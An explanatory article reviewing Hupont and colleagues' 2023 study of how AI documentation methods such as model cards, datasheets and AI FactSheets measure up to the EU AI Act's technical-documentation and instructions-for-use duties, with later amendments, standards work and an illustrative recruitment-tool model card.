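# "Documenting High-Risk AI: A European Regulatory Perspective" by Isabelle Hupont and colleagues (2023)

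## The article and the legal requirements it examines

*Documenting high-risk AI*, by Isabelle Hupont, Marina Micheli and colleagues (2023), examines how companies should document their artificial intelligence (AI) systems to comply with European law. It compares existing documentation methods, such as model cards (short standard descriptions of a trained model), with the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's draft AI Act, to assess whether these methods could become the basis of technical standards. The existing methods meet the requirements only in part, because they include little about legal compliance and omit risk management, which the draft Act would require companies to describe in detail.

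The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The 2023 article therefore examines a bill that later changed.

Isabelle Hupont, Marina Micheli, Blagoj Delipetrev, Emilia Gómez and Josep Soler Garrido published the article in May 2023 in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineers' association IEEE (volume 56, issue 5, pages 18 to 27). All five worked at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, so they were studying a bill that their own employer had written. That gives their reading of it some weight, but the article is not an official interpretation of the Act and has no legal force.

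### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission built the Act around levels of risk. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum* that introduced the 2021 proposal, the Act bans a few practices because they are so harmful. High-risk systems stay legal but must meet a set of requirements before anyone can sell them in the EU. Some other systems are subject only to a light disclosure duty, such as letting people know that they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds almost no requirements for the rest, which is most AI.

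An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, such as part of a medical device. It may also serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. In *High-risk AI systems*, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls the intended purpose a decisive factor. For example, a ranking algorithm would fall under Annex III if it sorted job applicants, but not if it sorted holiday photographs.

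A software firm might sell a tool that ranks job applicants from their applications, and an employer might use the ranking to decide whom to interview. Under the definitions that accompany artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the firm is the provider, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, and the employer is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. "Documenting High-Risk AI" examines two duties, both of which fall on the provider. The provider must draw up technical documentation for the authorities and give the deployer instructions for use, but the applicants receive neither document.

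### The technical documentation: Article 11 and Annex IV

The provider must prepare a file before the tool goes on the market and keep it up to date afterwards. Under the text in force, in the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this themselves. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to carry out conformity assessments, the checks that a system must pass before sale.

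Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment tool normally carries out this check itself, without a notified body, so no outsider has to read the file before employers start using the tool. If an authority later becomes suspicious, it will ask for the file, and much of its case will depend on what the provider wrote down at the time.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points. A provider covers them as far as they apply to its system. For example, the first point includes photographs of a product's exterior, which don't apply to recruitment software.

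1. A general description. The provider states what the system is for, which version this is, what other software or hardware it connects to, what it runs on and in what form customers get it. The provider also describes the screen that the deployer sees and encloses the instructions for use. Here the software firm would write that its tool orders applications for a given vacancy, and perhaps that it is unfit for deciding promotions.
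2. How the system works and how the provider built it. This is by far the longest point. It runs from the development steps, including any ready-made models from other companies, through the system's logic, architecture and computing resources, to the training data, the human oversight it needs, its cybersecurity and its tests, with signed and dated reports. The provider must also give reasons for the main design choices and say what the system optimises for. For the ranking tool that last item matters a great deal. If the firm trained the tool on an employer's past hires, the tool will tend to favour the people whom recruiters used to favour, and an inspector could discover this from the passages on labelling and optimisation.
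3. Monitoring, functioning and control. The provider sets out what the system can and cannot do, how accurate it is overall and for specific groups of people, and what unintended outcomes and risks, including discrimination, it can foresee. A tool might, say, rank people with career breaks less reliably than others.
4. Why the chosen performance metrics suit the system. An employer who interviews only the top ten applicants gains little from an accuracy figure averaged over five hundred.
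5. The risk management system that Article 9 requires. This is the firm's continuing procedure for finding and reducing risks, so a list of known defects would not be enough.
6. The relevant changes that the provider has made to the system over its lifecycle.
7. The harmonised standards that the provider applied. These are European technical standards that bring a presumption of compliance with the law. A provider that used none must describe in detail how it met the requirements instead.
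8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity, the formal statement in which the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance.
9. The arrangements for evaluating the system once it is in use, together with the monitoring plan. For the ranking tool, the firm would have to explain how it will find out whether rankings get worse when the labour market shifts.

The nine points cover different kinds of information. Most of the first four describe a technical object, and someone who knows the model and its data could write them. Points 5 and 9 concern the company's own procedures, and points 7 and 8 its legal position. A template for describing a dataset or a model is clearly useful for the technical points but much less so for the procedural and legal ones, so a comparison like the article's was likely to reveal gaps.

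Point 2 of Annex IV requires the provider to describe its data requirements "in terms of datasheets". This bears directly on the article's question because AI researchers already used the word for a particular kind of dataset description. The 2021 draft used it too. Annex IV contains no datasheet template, only a list of what a datasheet should include: the data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned it. A provider could therefore fill in a researcher's datasheet and still not know whether an authority would accept it.

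### The instructions for use: Article 13

Article 11 gives the employer no right to see any of this file. The employer instead gets the instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what they must contain. Article 13 also requires providers to build high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output and use it properly, and good documentation does not excuse a system that nobody can understand.

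The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and deployers must be able to understand them. Concision and completeness conflict, and Article 13 contains no rule for balancing them. The instructions must give the provider's identity and contact details, the system's intended purpose, and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with the circumstances that might change those levels. The provider must also warn of known or foreseeable situations in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including situations that arise from predictable misuse.

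In some cases the provider must also explain how the system performs for specific groups, what input data it needs and how to interpret its output. The remaining items cover changes the provider has already planned, human oversight measures, computing and hardware needs, expected lifetime, maintenance, and how to collect and read the system's logs. Our employer might learn from such a document that the tool performs poorly on scanned applications, that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of success in the job, and that a person should review the applicants just below the cut-off.

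The employer needs clear instructions to carry out its own duties. Under Article 29 of the European Commission's 2021 draft, a user had to follow the instructions, use them to monitor the system, and suspend use and tell the provider or distributor if a serious risk appeared. It also had to use the information in them for any data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires before risky uses of personal data.

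The technical documentation and the instructions for use share much of their content. Annex IV and Article 13 both cover accuracy, oversight and input data, and the technical documentation includes a copy of the instructions. But an inspector wants evidence, including signed test reports, while a personnel manager wants to know when to distrust the ranking. A documentation method may therefore serve one of them well and be nearly useless to the other.

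### From the 2021 draft to the law in force

Hupont and colleagues worked from the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The structure of both duties survived the negotiations, and a reader of the article will recognise nearly everything in the present text. The vocabulary moved a little: the draft's "user" is now the "deployer", which at least removes the doubt whether a "user" of a recruitment tool is the employer or the applicant. The product laws that now stand in Annex I stood in Annex II of the draft. The changes of substance are these:

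| Subject | April 2021 draft | Text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the technical documentation (Article 11) | All the necessary information | The necessary information, in a clear and comprehensive form |
| Explaining outputs (Article 13) | Only the technical measures that help users interpret outputs | Also any capability of the system to help explain its output, and guidance on interpreting it |
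| Performance for groups of people (Article 13) | Required | Required "when appropriate", for specific persons or groups |
| Upkeep (Article 13) | Expected lifetime and maintenance | Also computing and hardware needs, and how often maintenance is due |
| Logs (Article 13) | No item | How deployers can collect, store and interpret them, where relevant |
| Performance metrics (Annex IV) | Which metrics the provider used | Also why they suit the system (the new point 4) |
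| Output (Annex IV) | No separate item | Expected output and its quality |
| Cybersecurity (Annex IV) | Metrics | A description of the measures in place |
| User interface (Annex IV) | No item | A basic description |
| Changes over the lifecycle (Annex IV) | Any change | Relevant changes made by the provider |

Most of these changes add work for the provider, though a few reduce it. The new point on metrics, which took Annex IV from eight points to nine, is probably the most demanding, because a provider can no longer report whichever number looks best. Under the draft, an employer could count on performance figures for the relevant groups, but a provider may now argue that such figures are not appropriate for the instructions. Annex IV still requires the technical documentation to include accuracy for specific groups, so an authority may see a disparity that the employer never hears about,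 which is troubling for a tool that ranks people.

The article's comparison is still useful because the main categories of information have not changed since the 2021 draft. But a method that covered everything in that draft could fall short today, for example on logs, so anyone who relies on the comparison for compliance would have to check the new items separately.

Legislators have since made a small change to Article 11. The 2024 text already let small and medium-sized firms supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. The regulation did not change Annex IV, although Article 11 allows the European Commission to update it as technology develops.

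Two other 2026 amendments affect who must document what. Under the 2021 draft, a company that changed the intended purpose of someone else's high-risk system became its provider, and the original provider no longer counted as one. The European Parliament and Council have now specified that the original provider must help the new one, including by handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit requirements of the Act, including those of Articles 11 and 13, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law that gives equivalent protection.

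### When the duties apply

No provider has to comply with either duty yet. The 2024 text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, would have applied the rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including our ranking tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. One reason the European Parliament and Council gave for the delay was that technical standards had arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

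If the software firm puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the requirements apply only if the firm significantly changes its design after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged ranking tool for years without its provider ever having to write the documentation that Annex IV describes.

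## How six documentation methods compare with the law

AI developers had been voluntarily describing their datasets and models in standard formats, mostly for one another, for about three years before the Commission proposed the Act. If one of those formats already covered the information that Articles 11 and 13 require, standards bodies could adapt it instead of starting from scratch. Hupont and colleagues checked whether any did by turning the legal text into a checklist and comparing six well-known methods with it.

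### From legal text to 20 information elements

The draft Act sets out its documentation duties in long sentences that combine several requirements, and a template may meet only some of the requirements in a sentence. The researchers therefore split the duties into 20 information elements, some about the AI system and some about its datasets, and judged how well each method covered them. Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) summarise the comparison and results in *AI Cards*.

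The Act doesn't specify 20 elements. Golpayegani and others had earlier identified 50 elements in Annex IV, and *RAD-AI* (2026), which rates ways of documenting software architecture, divides the same annex into ten categories. The choice can affect a method's score. Annex IV's requirements for training data could count as one element, or as six if origin, scope, main characteristics, selection, labelling and cleaning count separately. A dataset template would then score six points instead of one.

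A month later, *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2023) did a similar exercise on a smaller scale. It tied each element to a provision of the draft Act. "Intended purpose" and "foreseeable misuse", for instance, come from the definitions in Article 3. It then graded each method's coverage of each element as good, technical only, or absent. It based the grades on published examples, so they could reflect what people had written with a method as well as its blank form.

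### The six methods

Golpayegani and colleagues describe the six methods as the most widely used. Later in 2023, Micheli, Hupont and colleagues chose six influential methods as the starting point for a larger review, *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches*. They looked for fast-growing citations, adoption by practitioners and prominent organisations behind the method. Five of their six methods were the same, but a format for describing language data replaced the OECD's framework.

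Half of the methods in the original comparison describe data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues first published Datasheets for Datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a specification sheet. A datasheet is a questionnaire for a dataset's creators about why they collected the data, what it contains, how they gathered and labelled it, and what it is fit for. The maker of our applicant-ranking tool would use one to describe the past applications used to train the tool.

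The Dataset Nutrition Label, also from 2018, is modelled on food labels. It consists of modules that a developer can combine, and software can compute some of them from the data. Labels like this are quick to read and easy to compare, though Micheli and colleagues point out that the automatic parts of such tools cannot handle complex data such as images or sound.

Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google proposed the Accountability for Machine Learning framework in 2021. They treat a dataset as a piece of engineering, with separate documents for its requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance. The framework takes more work than a datasheet, but it records decisions as well as the dataset's properties, which is closer to Annex IV's approach to development.

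The other three methods cover more than the data. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google introduced Model Cards in 2019 as a short information sheet on a trained model, mainly for other developers. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, can generate them automatically. Model Cards have since become common. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) counted about two million cards for the three million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They checked only that a file existed, so some cards may be nearly empty.

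IBM's AI FactSheets, also from 2019, is a questionnaire in which a company describes the purpose, performance, safety, security and origins of its AI service, which may contain several models. IBM's researchers modelled the questionnaire on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. The EU declaration that Annex IV requires is a similar document.

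The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published its Framework for the Classification of AI Systems in 2022. The framework is also a questionnaire, but it is meant for regulators and the public. It sorts systems by their effect on people and the planet, their economic context, their data, their model and their task. A government could use it to compare a recruitment tool with a medical scanner, but comparing systems is different from documenting how a firm built them.

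A method's form matters as well as its subject. Micheli and colleagues found that questionnaires usually go deeper than information sheets and make developers think about misuse, but open questions can lead to vague answers. Questions used for regulation have to be narrow and clear, or they may create an illusion of transparency. Information sheets are shorter and more structured, so developers have less room to evade or explain.

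### What the comparison found

AI FactSheets had the highest overall coverage, followed by Model Cards and the OECD framework. That order makes sense because the Act regulates systems, and a service that a company sells is much closer to a system than a trained model or a dataset is. The ranking tool, for example, consists of a model, the software that reads applications, the screen that recruiters see and the rules that turn scores into a list. A questionnaire about the service can cover all of these parts, while a model card has an obvious place only for the model.

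Most of the six methods covered the data-related elements well, and the three data methods did so best. But the data methods left out technical information about AI systems, though accounts differ slightly on how much. Golpayegani and colleagues write that these methods do not cover it, while Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, writes that they "fail to fully cover" it. Either way, a firm could complete an excellent datasheet on its past applications, and an inspector would still not know how accurately the tool ranks people or what it optimises for. This is not really a fault in the datasheet, since Gebru and colleagues never intended it for that purpose, but a provider would need at least one other method alongside it.

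Combining methods would not close every gap, because legal compliance and risk management received little attention throughout. *Use case cards* adds a weakness that is easier to overlook, in how the methods describe a system's use. It rates Model Cards, AI FactSheets, the OECD framework and four other methods on the information needed to work out a system's risk level:

| Information | Methods with no coverage (of 7) | Methods with only technical coverage |
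|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | 0 | 2 |
| Context of use | 4 | 1 |
| User | 2 | 0 |
| People affected | 4 | 0 |
| Input data | 1 | 3 |
| Outputs | 2 | 2 |
| Foreseeable misuse | 1 | 1 |
| Type of product | 7 | 0 |
| Whether it is a safety component | 7 | 0 |
| Application area | 5 | 0 |

The items covered worst are product type, safety function and application area, which determine whether the strict rules apply. An inspector might therefore be unable to confirm from a completed form that a system is high-risk. Every method has some place for the intended purpose, but Hupont and her co-authors found the questions too broad and the published answers not detailed enough for legal use. AI FactSheets, for instance, includes the question "What is the intended use of the service output?" A firm could answer "to support recruitment" without saying whether the tool advertises vacancies or rejects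 applicants.

*RAD-AI* reports almost the reverse pattern for general software documentation. It rates arc42 and C4, two established ways of describing software architecture, against its ten Annex IV categories and finds that neither has a place for data governance, training methods or human oversight. These software templates lack what the AI community's data methods handle best, which suggests that the gaps mostly reflect what each template's designers meant to describe.

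*Stronger Together* (2023), published in the same month as the article, does not treat the gaps as serious. It predicts that developers will use model cards to comply with Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV, because a card can hold a considerable amount of the required information. That is compatible with model cards ranking second or third in coverage. The two papers disagree about how to handle the information a card leaves out, and a concrete card makes it easier to see how much is missing.

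### An illustration: a model card for the ranking tool

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the standard card's nine sections. The example below, which is invented along with all its figures, shows how our software firm might fill them in.

1. Model details. Developer and contact address; version 3.2, March 2027, which adds support for Polish applications; a model that scores written applications against a vacancy; commercial licence.
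2. Intended use. Ordering the applications for one vacancy so that a recruiter can decide whom to interview. Unsuitable for promotions or dismissals.
3. Factors. Performance may vary with sex, age, career breaks, language and whether the application is a scan.
4. Metrics. The share of applicants shortlisted by experienced recruiters who also appear in the tool's top ten. The firm chose this because most customers interview about ten people.
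5. Evaluation data. 20,000 applications to 12 employers in 2026.
6. Training data. 400,000 applications from 2018 to 2025, with the employers' hiring decisions.
7. Quantitative analyses. 84% overall, 71% for applicants with a career break and 66% for scanned applications.
8. Ethical considerations. Past hiring decisions may contain recruiters' prejudices. The firm removed names and photographs.
9. Caveats and recommendations. A person should read the applications just below the cut-off.

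This is a better card than most. Set against the nine points of the European Commission's Annex IV, it gives this result:

| Annex IV point | Result | What the card contains or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Partly answered | Purpose, version and developer, but no connected software, user interface or instructions for use |
| 2. Development | Partly answered | Model type, data and test results, but no architecture, reasons for design choices, labelling method, cybersecurity or signed reports |
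| 3. Monitoring and control | Partly answered | Accuracy by group and some risks, but little on human oversight |
| 4. Suitability of metrics | Answered | The metric and the reason for it |
| 5. Risk management system | Blank | One risk and one remedy, but no procedure |
| 6. Changes over the lifecycle | Partly answered | The latest change only |
| 7. Harmonised standards | Blank | No section for them |
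| 8. Declaration of conformity | Blank | No section for it |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | Blank | No section for it |

The card fully covers one point, partly covers four and leaves four blank. This count overstates the card's coverage, because point 2 makes up a large part of the annex and the card barely begins to address it. The firm could describe a risk management procedure under "Ethical considerations", but nothing on the form prompts it to.

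An AI FactSheet would do somewhat better on point 2 because it includes questions about security. The model card is a poor technical file, but it is already quite useful to the employer and may be a decent first draft of the instructions for use. Its figure for career breaks and its advice about the cut-off are the kind of information Article 13 requires in those instructions, though the employer would still need to know how to keep logs and what maintenance to expect.

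### What a coverage rating leaves out

The firm could have written "recruitment data" under training data and "may contain bias" under ethical considerations, and the model card method would have had the same coverage. The method is rated on the questions on the form, whereas compliance with the law depends on the answers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which the documentation should contain the information "necessary to assess the compliance of the AI system".

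In practice, model cards often lack these answers. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 models' cards for basic items from the standard form. About 99% had nothing on unsuitable uses, 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations, and 85% did not describe direct use.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, got better figures from 100 model cards on Hugging Face. They distinguished detailed treatment of a topic from a bare mention, which a coverage rating of the blank form cannot do. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, usually in detail. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% bias and fairness, but often superficially. Roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, against 1% in the other study. Such a large difference must come from the choice of models or from what the researchers counted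 as an answer, so neither figure is a safe estimate for model cards in general. Both studies, however, found that developers neglect the topics that matter most for a high-risk system.

The contrast is sharpest for data, which the six methods covered best. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite Kapitsaki's analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards on Hugging Face, which found that only 3.47% described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Good questions about data have been available since 2018, but most people who publish datasets evidently don't answer them.

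A form can be complete and still nearly uninformative. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models from the information their developers had published. Every required field was present, so an authority that checked only for those fields would have passed every inventory. But the required fields covered little more than the structure of the file and the identity of the model, and the inventories contained little information about limitations or responsible use.

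These studies are limited to voluntary documentation, much of it for free models whose developers had no legal duty to write anything. A provider that faces a fine would presumably take more care, but there is little sign of that yet. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million cards, along with discussions and change records, and found that explicit references to the AI Act were rare. These mostly dealt with who was responsible for compliance and seldom with how anyone achieved it. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet observe how well providers fill in these forms under legal pressure.

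Documentation can be complete and honest and still not suit its readers. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, argued that no single form of documentation can serve every group equally well. Their examples were the technical reports on Llama 2 and GPT-4, two language models from 2023. Such reports can run to more than 50 dense pages, and are valuable to researchers but hard for anyone else to read. NIST, the US standards agency, says in draft guidance that adding information can make a document harder to understand and maintain, and more likely to be out of date. A coverage rating favours the method with the most questions and ignores these drawbacks. That may be acceptable for the technical file, but the employer's personnel manager needs a short document.

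The ratings also depend on judgement. In their later review, Micheli and colleagues each proposed classifications and then settled them in meetings, which is sensible but doesn't show how often they disagreed. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues had two people label the same material independently and reported agreement of 96% overall and 85% for online discussions. Those two people mostly had to recognise what a text was about. Deciding whether a question about "intended use" covers a legal concept well is harder, and raters would probably disagree more.

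Any overall ranking also depends on how much weight each element gets. Mamirov and colleagues gave safety evaluation 25% of their total score and technical implementation only 5%, and found that this revealed gaps that equal weights had hidden. An inspector who cared most about discrimination might likewise rank the six methods differently from one who cared most about cybersecurity. Different weights might change the exact order of the top three, but the finding that data methods omit much about the system would hold under almost any weighting.

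The researchers rated the methods against the 2021 draft of the law, which later changed. Model cards already had a place in 2019 for one requirement added later, the reasons for choosing particular metrics, but the standard card has no section for the new item on logs.

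## The article's recommendations and the standards that followed

None of the six methods met all of the law's requirements, but a standards committee could still have started from one and filled in the gaps. Hupont and colleagues assessed the methods with this use in mind and recommended how to develop them for it. More than three years later, there is apparently still no European standard covering all the technical documentation. Standards bodies are instead drafting separate standards on risk management, logging, data and other subjects, and a provider may have to collect documentation rules from each.

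### How a harmonised standard works

The Act's requirements are general because they apply to recruitment software and medical scanners alike. For example, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events in logs. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, is drafting a standard called *AI trustworthiness framework* that makes this duty more specific. Under the draft, the provider must ask whether each hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm and, if so, keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. The maker of our ranking tool would have to work out how long a rejected applicant might take to discover that the tool had misread their application, and a few weeks of logs would probably not be enough.

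A standard could do the same for documentation. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that a risk management duty "that lives only in law remains a general principle". It proposes that standards specify the content and format of technical documentation, with sections on data governance, the model, training and evaluation, performance claims, risk controls and change history. Model cards and datasheets were natural starting points for such a standard because they already cover several of these subjects and many developers know how to use them. A committee would still have had to write most of the section on risk controls itself.

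A harmonised standard takes several steps to gain legal effect. The European Commission requests it, and CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC write it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published text and, if it accurately reflects the Act, submits a reference to the standard for the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette. Following the standard brings a presumption of conformity only after this step, and only for the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised documentation standard could have settled, for instance, whether a researcher's datasheet is enough where Annex IV requires "datasheets".

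### What the Commission requested

The Commission issued its standardisation request in May 2023 and amended it in January 2025, as Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The article was published in the same month as the request, too late to influence it, but its authors worked for the Commission and may have made their case internally.

Golpayegani and colleagues reported in 2024 that the draft request did not ask for standards on documenting data, models or AI systems. The standards bodies' work plan therefore included none, and by June 2024 there was still no harmonised standard for the documentation that Annex IV requires. The Commission may have expected each standard to cover documentation for its own subject.

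The later work programme fits that explanation. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's standards portal, lists the main projects of JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI. By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more. None of the main projects deals specifically with technical documentation, but several overlap with it:

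| Standard | Subject | Related information |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | The provider's own procedures |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Annex IV, point 5 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Logs, in the instructions for use |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Instructions for use |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Oversight measures, in point 2 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Security measures, in point 2 |
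| prEN 18283 | Bias | Risks of discrimination, in point 3 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Training data, in point 2 |

Only EN 18286 was finished by then. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard under the Act when the Commission announced its reference in the *Official Journal* on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The standard covers how a company manages quality, so it should help our software firm organise its documentation work, but the firm will still need to decide how to describe its training data.

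The logging draft shows how documentation rules may end up scattered across several standards. Its documentation clause covers the technical documentation and the instructions for use under separate headings, but takes up no more than one of the draft's 21 pages. The draft also relies on three other standards, which cover quality management, risk management and the international approach to logging. CEN-CENELEC plan to publish a guide to how the standards fit together, the *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, but it will contain no requirements, and following it will not give a presumption of conformity.

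CEN opened the draft logging standard to comments and voting in May 2026 and expects to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties start to apply to recruitment tools. The Commission will review it after publication. The quality management standard had been published by July 2026 but did not get its reference until October. A similar delay for the logging standard would leave providers only a few months to adapt.

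CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary exception to speed up the process. A draft can skip the final vote if the first round goes well, and the committee then deals with any comments in the next version. Trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies can comment on drafts, but under this exception, if an equality body found a weakness affecting job applicants, it might have to wait until the second edition for a fix. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness.

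EN ISO/IEC 12792, a European standard adopted in 2025, comes closer to the article's recommendations. It is a taxonomy of the information that organisations can disclose about AI systems. According to *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), the entry for the draft from the German standards institute DIN, it defines information elements and their relevance to different groups. A shared vocabulary would help two firms mean the same thing by "intended purpose". But the taxonomy applies to any organisation and any use of AI, so a provider still has to work out which elements the Act requires. It is also not the harmonised documentation standard that providers lack, since EN 18286 was the first standard to get harmonised status.

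The United States has come much closer to turning datasheets and model cards into standards. NIST began a project in March 2025 to prepare early drafts of AI standards, and its documentation draft contains one template for datasets and another for models, but no separate template for a complete system.

### ETSI's guidelines

The most detailed European guidance is *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), from ETSI, the standards body for telecommunications. It is a technical report containing only recommendations, not a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

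ETSI starts from the view that no single format suits every situation, and proposes a procedure in three steps:

1. Decide what the documentation is for, including which legal requirements apply.
2. For each document, choose its subject, authors and readers, the stage of the system's life at which to write or update it, and a suitable form.
3. List the information elements, pick an existing template if one fits, and write the document.

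For the ranking tool, the firm might identify in the first step that the employer needs instructions. In the second, it might choose a short information sheet for personnel managers and decide to revise the sheet whenever it retrains the model. ETSI also uses recruitment software as an example. It suggests giving the customer a summary of the tool's fairness figures, while an auditor could use a questionnaire about training data, bias detection and results for different groups.

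For Article 11, ETSI recommends a master file that follows the structure of Annex IV and includes a table linking each requirement in Articles 9 to 15 to the evidence for it. The table should make an inspector's work much easier, and it would also show the firm which requirements it has no evidence for.

The older methods become parts of this file. ETSI recommends datasheets and nutrition labels for data, model cards for accuracy and robustness, and existing ISO standards for risk management. It also suggests assurance cases, a method from safety engineering that breaks a claim such as "this system is fair" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. ETSI concedes that the evidence must come from other documents and that the reasoning may be highly subjective.

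The article includes two worked examples. The first is HECA v2, a virtual assistant that answers questions about heart failure. A plain table describes the whole system, and a model card describes only the question-answering component. The second example documents person detection for construction machinery, with a general description and an account of the data. Neither contains a sample risk management file or monitoring plan. These would have been useful, because the older templates offer providers the least help with those parts.

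### Whether ETSI's findings agree with the article

ETSI also compared twelve existing methods with the final Act, including all six in the article except the OECD framework. The article is not among ETSI's 91 references, so this appears to be a separate analysis.

The analysts divided the required information into 29 elements: seven about data, twelve about the system and ten about controls, meaning safeguards such as human oversight. They gave a method a mark for an element if it covered the element fully or partly. Adding up the marks for the five shared methods gives this result:

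| Method | Data (of 7) | System (of 12) | Controls (of 10) | Total (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI FactSheets | 7 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| Model Cards | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Accountability for Machine Learning | 7 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Datasheets for Datasets | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

This supports the article's main findings. Among the methods in both comparisons, AI FactSheets again rank first and Model Cards second, and the three data methods get no marks for system information. Three methods that the article did not compare score higher than Model Cards. System Cards and Method Cards get 16 marks each, and Model Facts Labels, designed for a hospital's sepsis prediction model, get 15.

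No method got a mark for hardware, the user interface, interaction with other systems or cybersecurity. The lack of marks for cybersecurity is odd because IBM's questionnaire includes questions about security, so the analysts probably read that element narrowly. Only AI FactSheets got marks for human oversight, monitoring and evaluation after sale.

The article found that the methods it compared paid little attention to risk management, whereas ETSI gave ten of its twelve methods a mark for it. The scoring explains most of the difference, since a brief section on possible harms earns the same mark as a full description of how a company finds and reduces risks. In its summary, ETSI reported that most methods cover controls superficially or not at all, which is much closer to the article's finding. More than two years after the article appeared, ETSI concluded that there was an "urgent need"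 for a more complete and integrated framework.

### What providers can use in the meantime

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a guide to technical documentation for the period before harmonised standards are ready. The guide is not legally binding and does not replace the Act, but it shows providers what one national authority considers good practice. AESIA wrote this version before the July 2026 amendments and promised to update it once the EU had adopted them. The guide lists international standards on AI management systems and AI risk management among the relevant technical references.

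Those two are only a start. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, broke the Act's requirements down into checks that an assessor could carry out, and linked each check to existing standards or other recognised sources. For technical documentation they identified five items:

| Item | Relevant international documents |
|---|---|
| System overview and intended purpose | ISO/IEC 42001, 23894 and 22989 |
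| Design and architecture | ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 |
| Datasets and their origin | ISO/IEC 42001, 5259-1 and TR 24027; ISO 8000-8 |
| Performance and validation | ISO/IEC 42001, 23894, 24029 (parts 1 and 2), 24970, 27001 and 27005 |
| Evidence of compliance | ISO/IEC 42001, 23894, 27001 and 27005 |

That makes ten different standards and reports, counting the two parts of 24029 as one. Their subjects include AI terminology, data quality, the robustness of neural networks and information security. One, 24970 on logging, was still under development in July 2026. The list leaves out industry-specific standards, so a medical device maker would need more.

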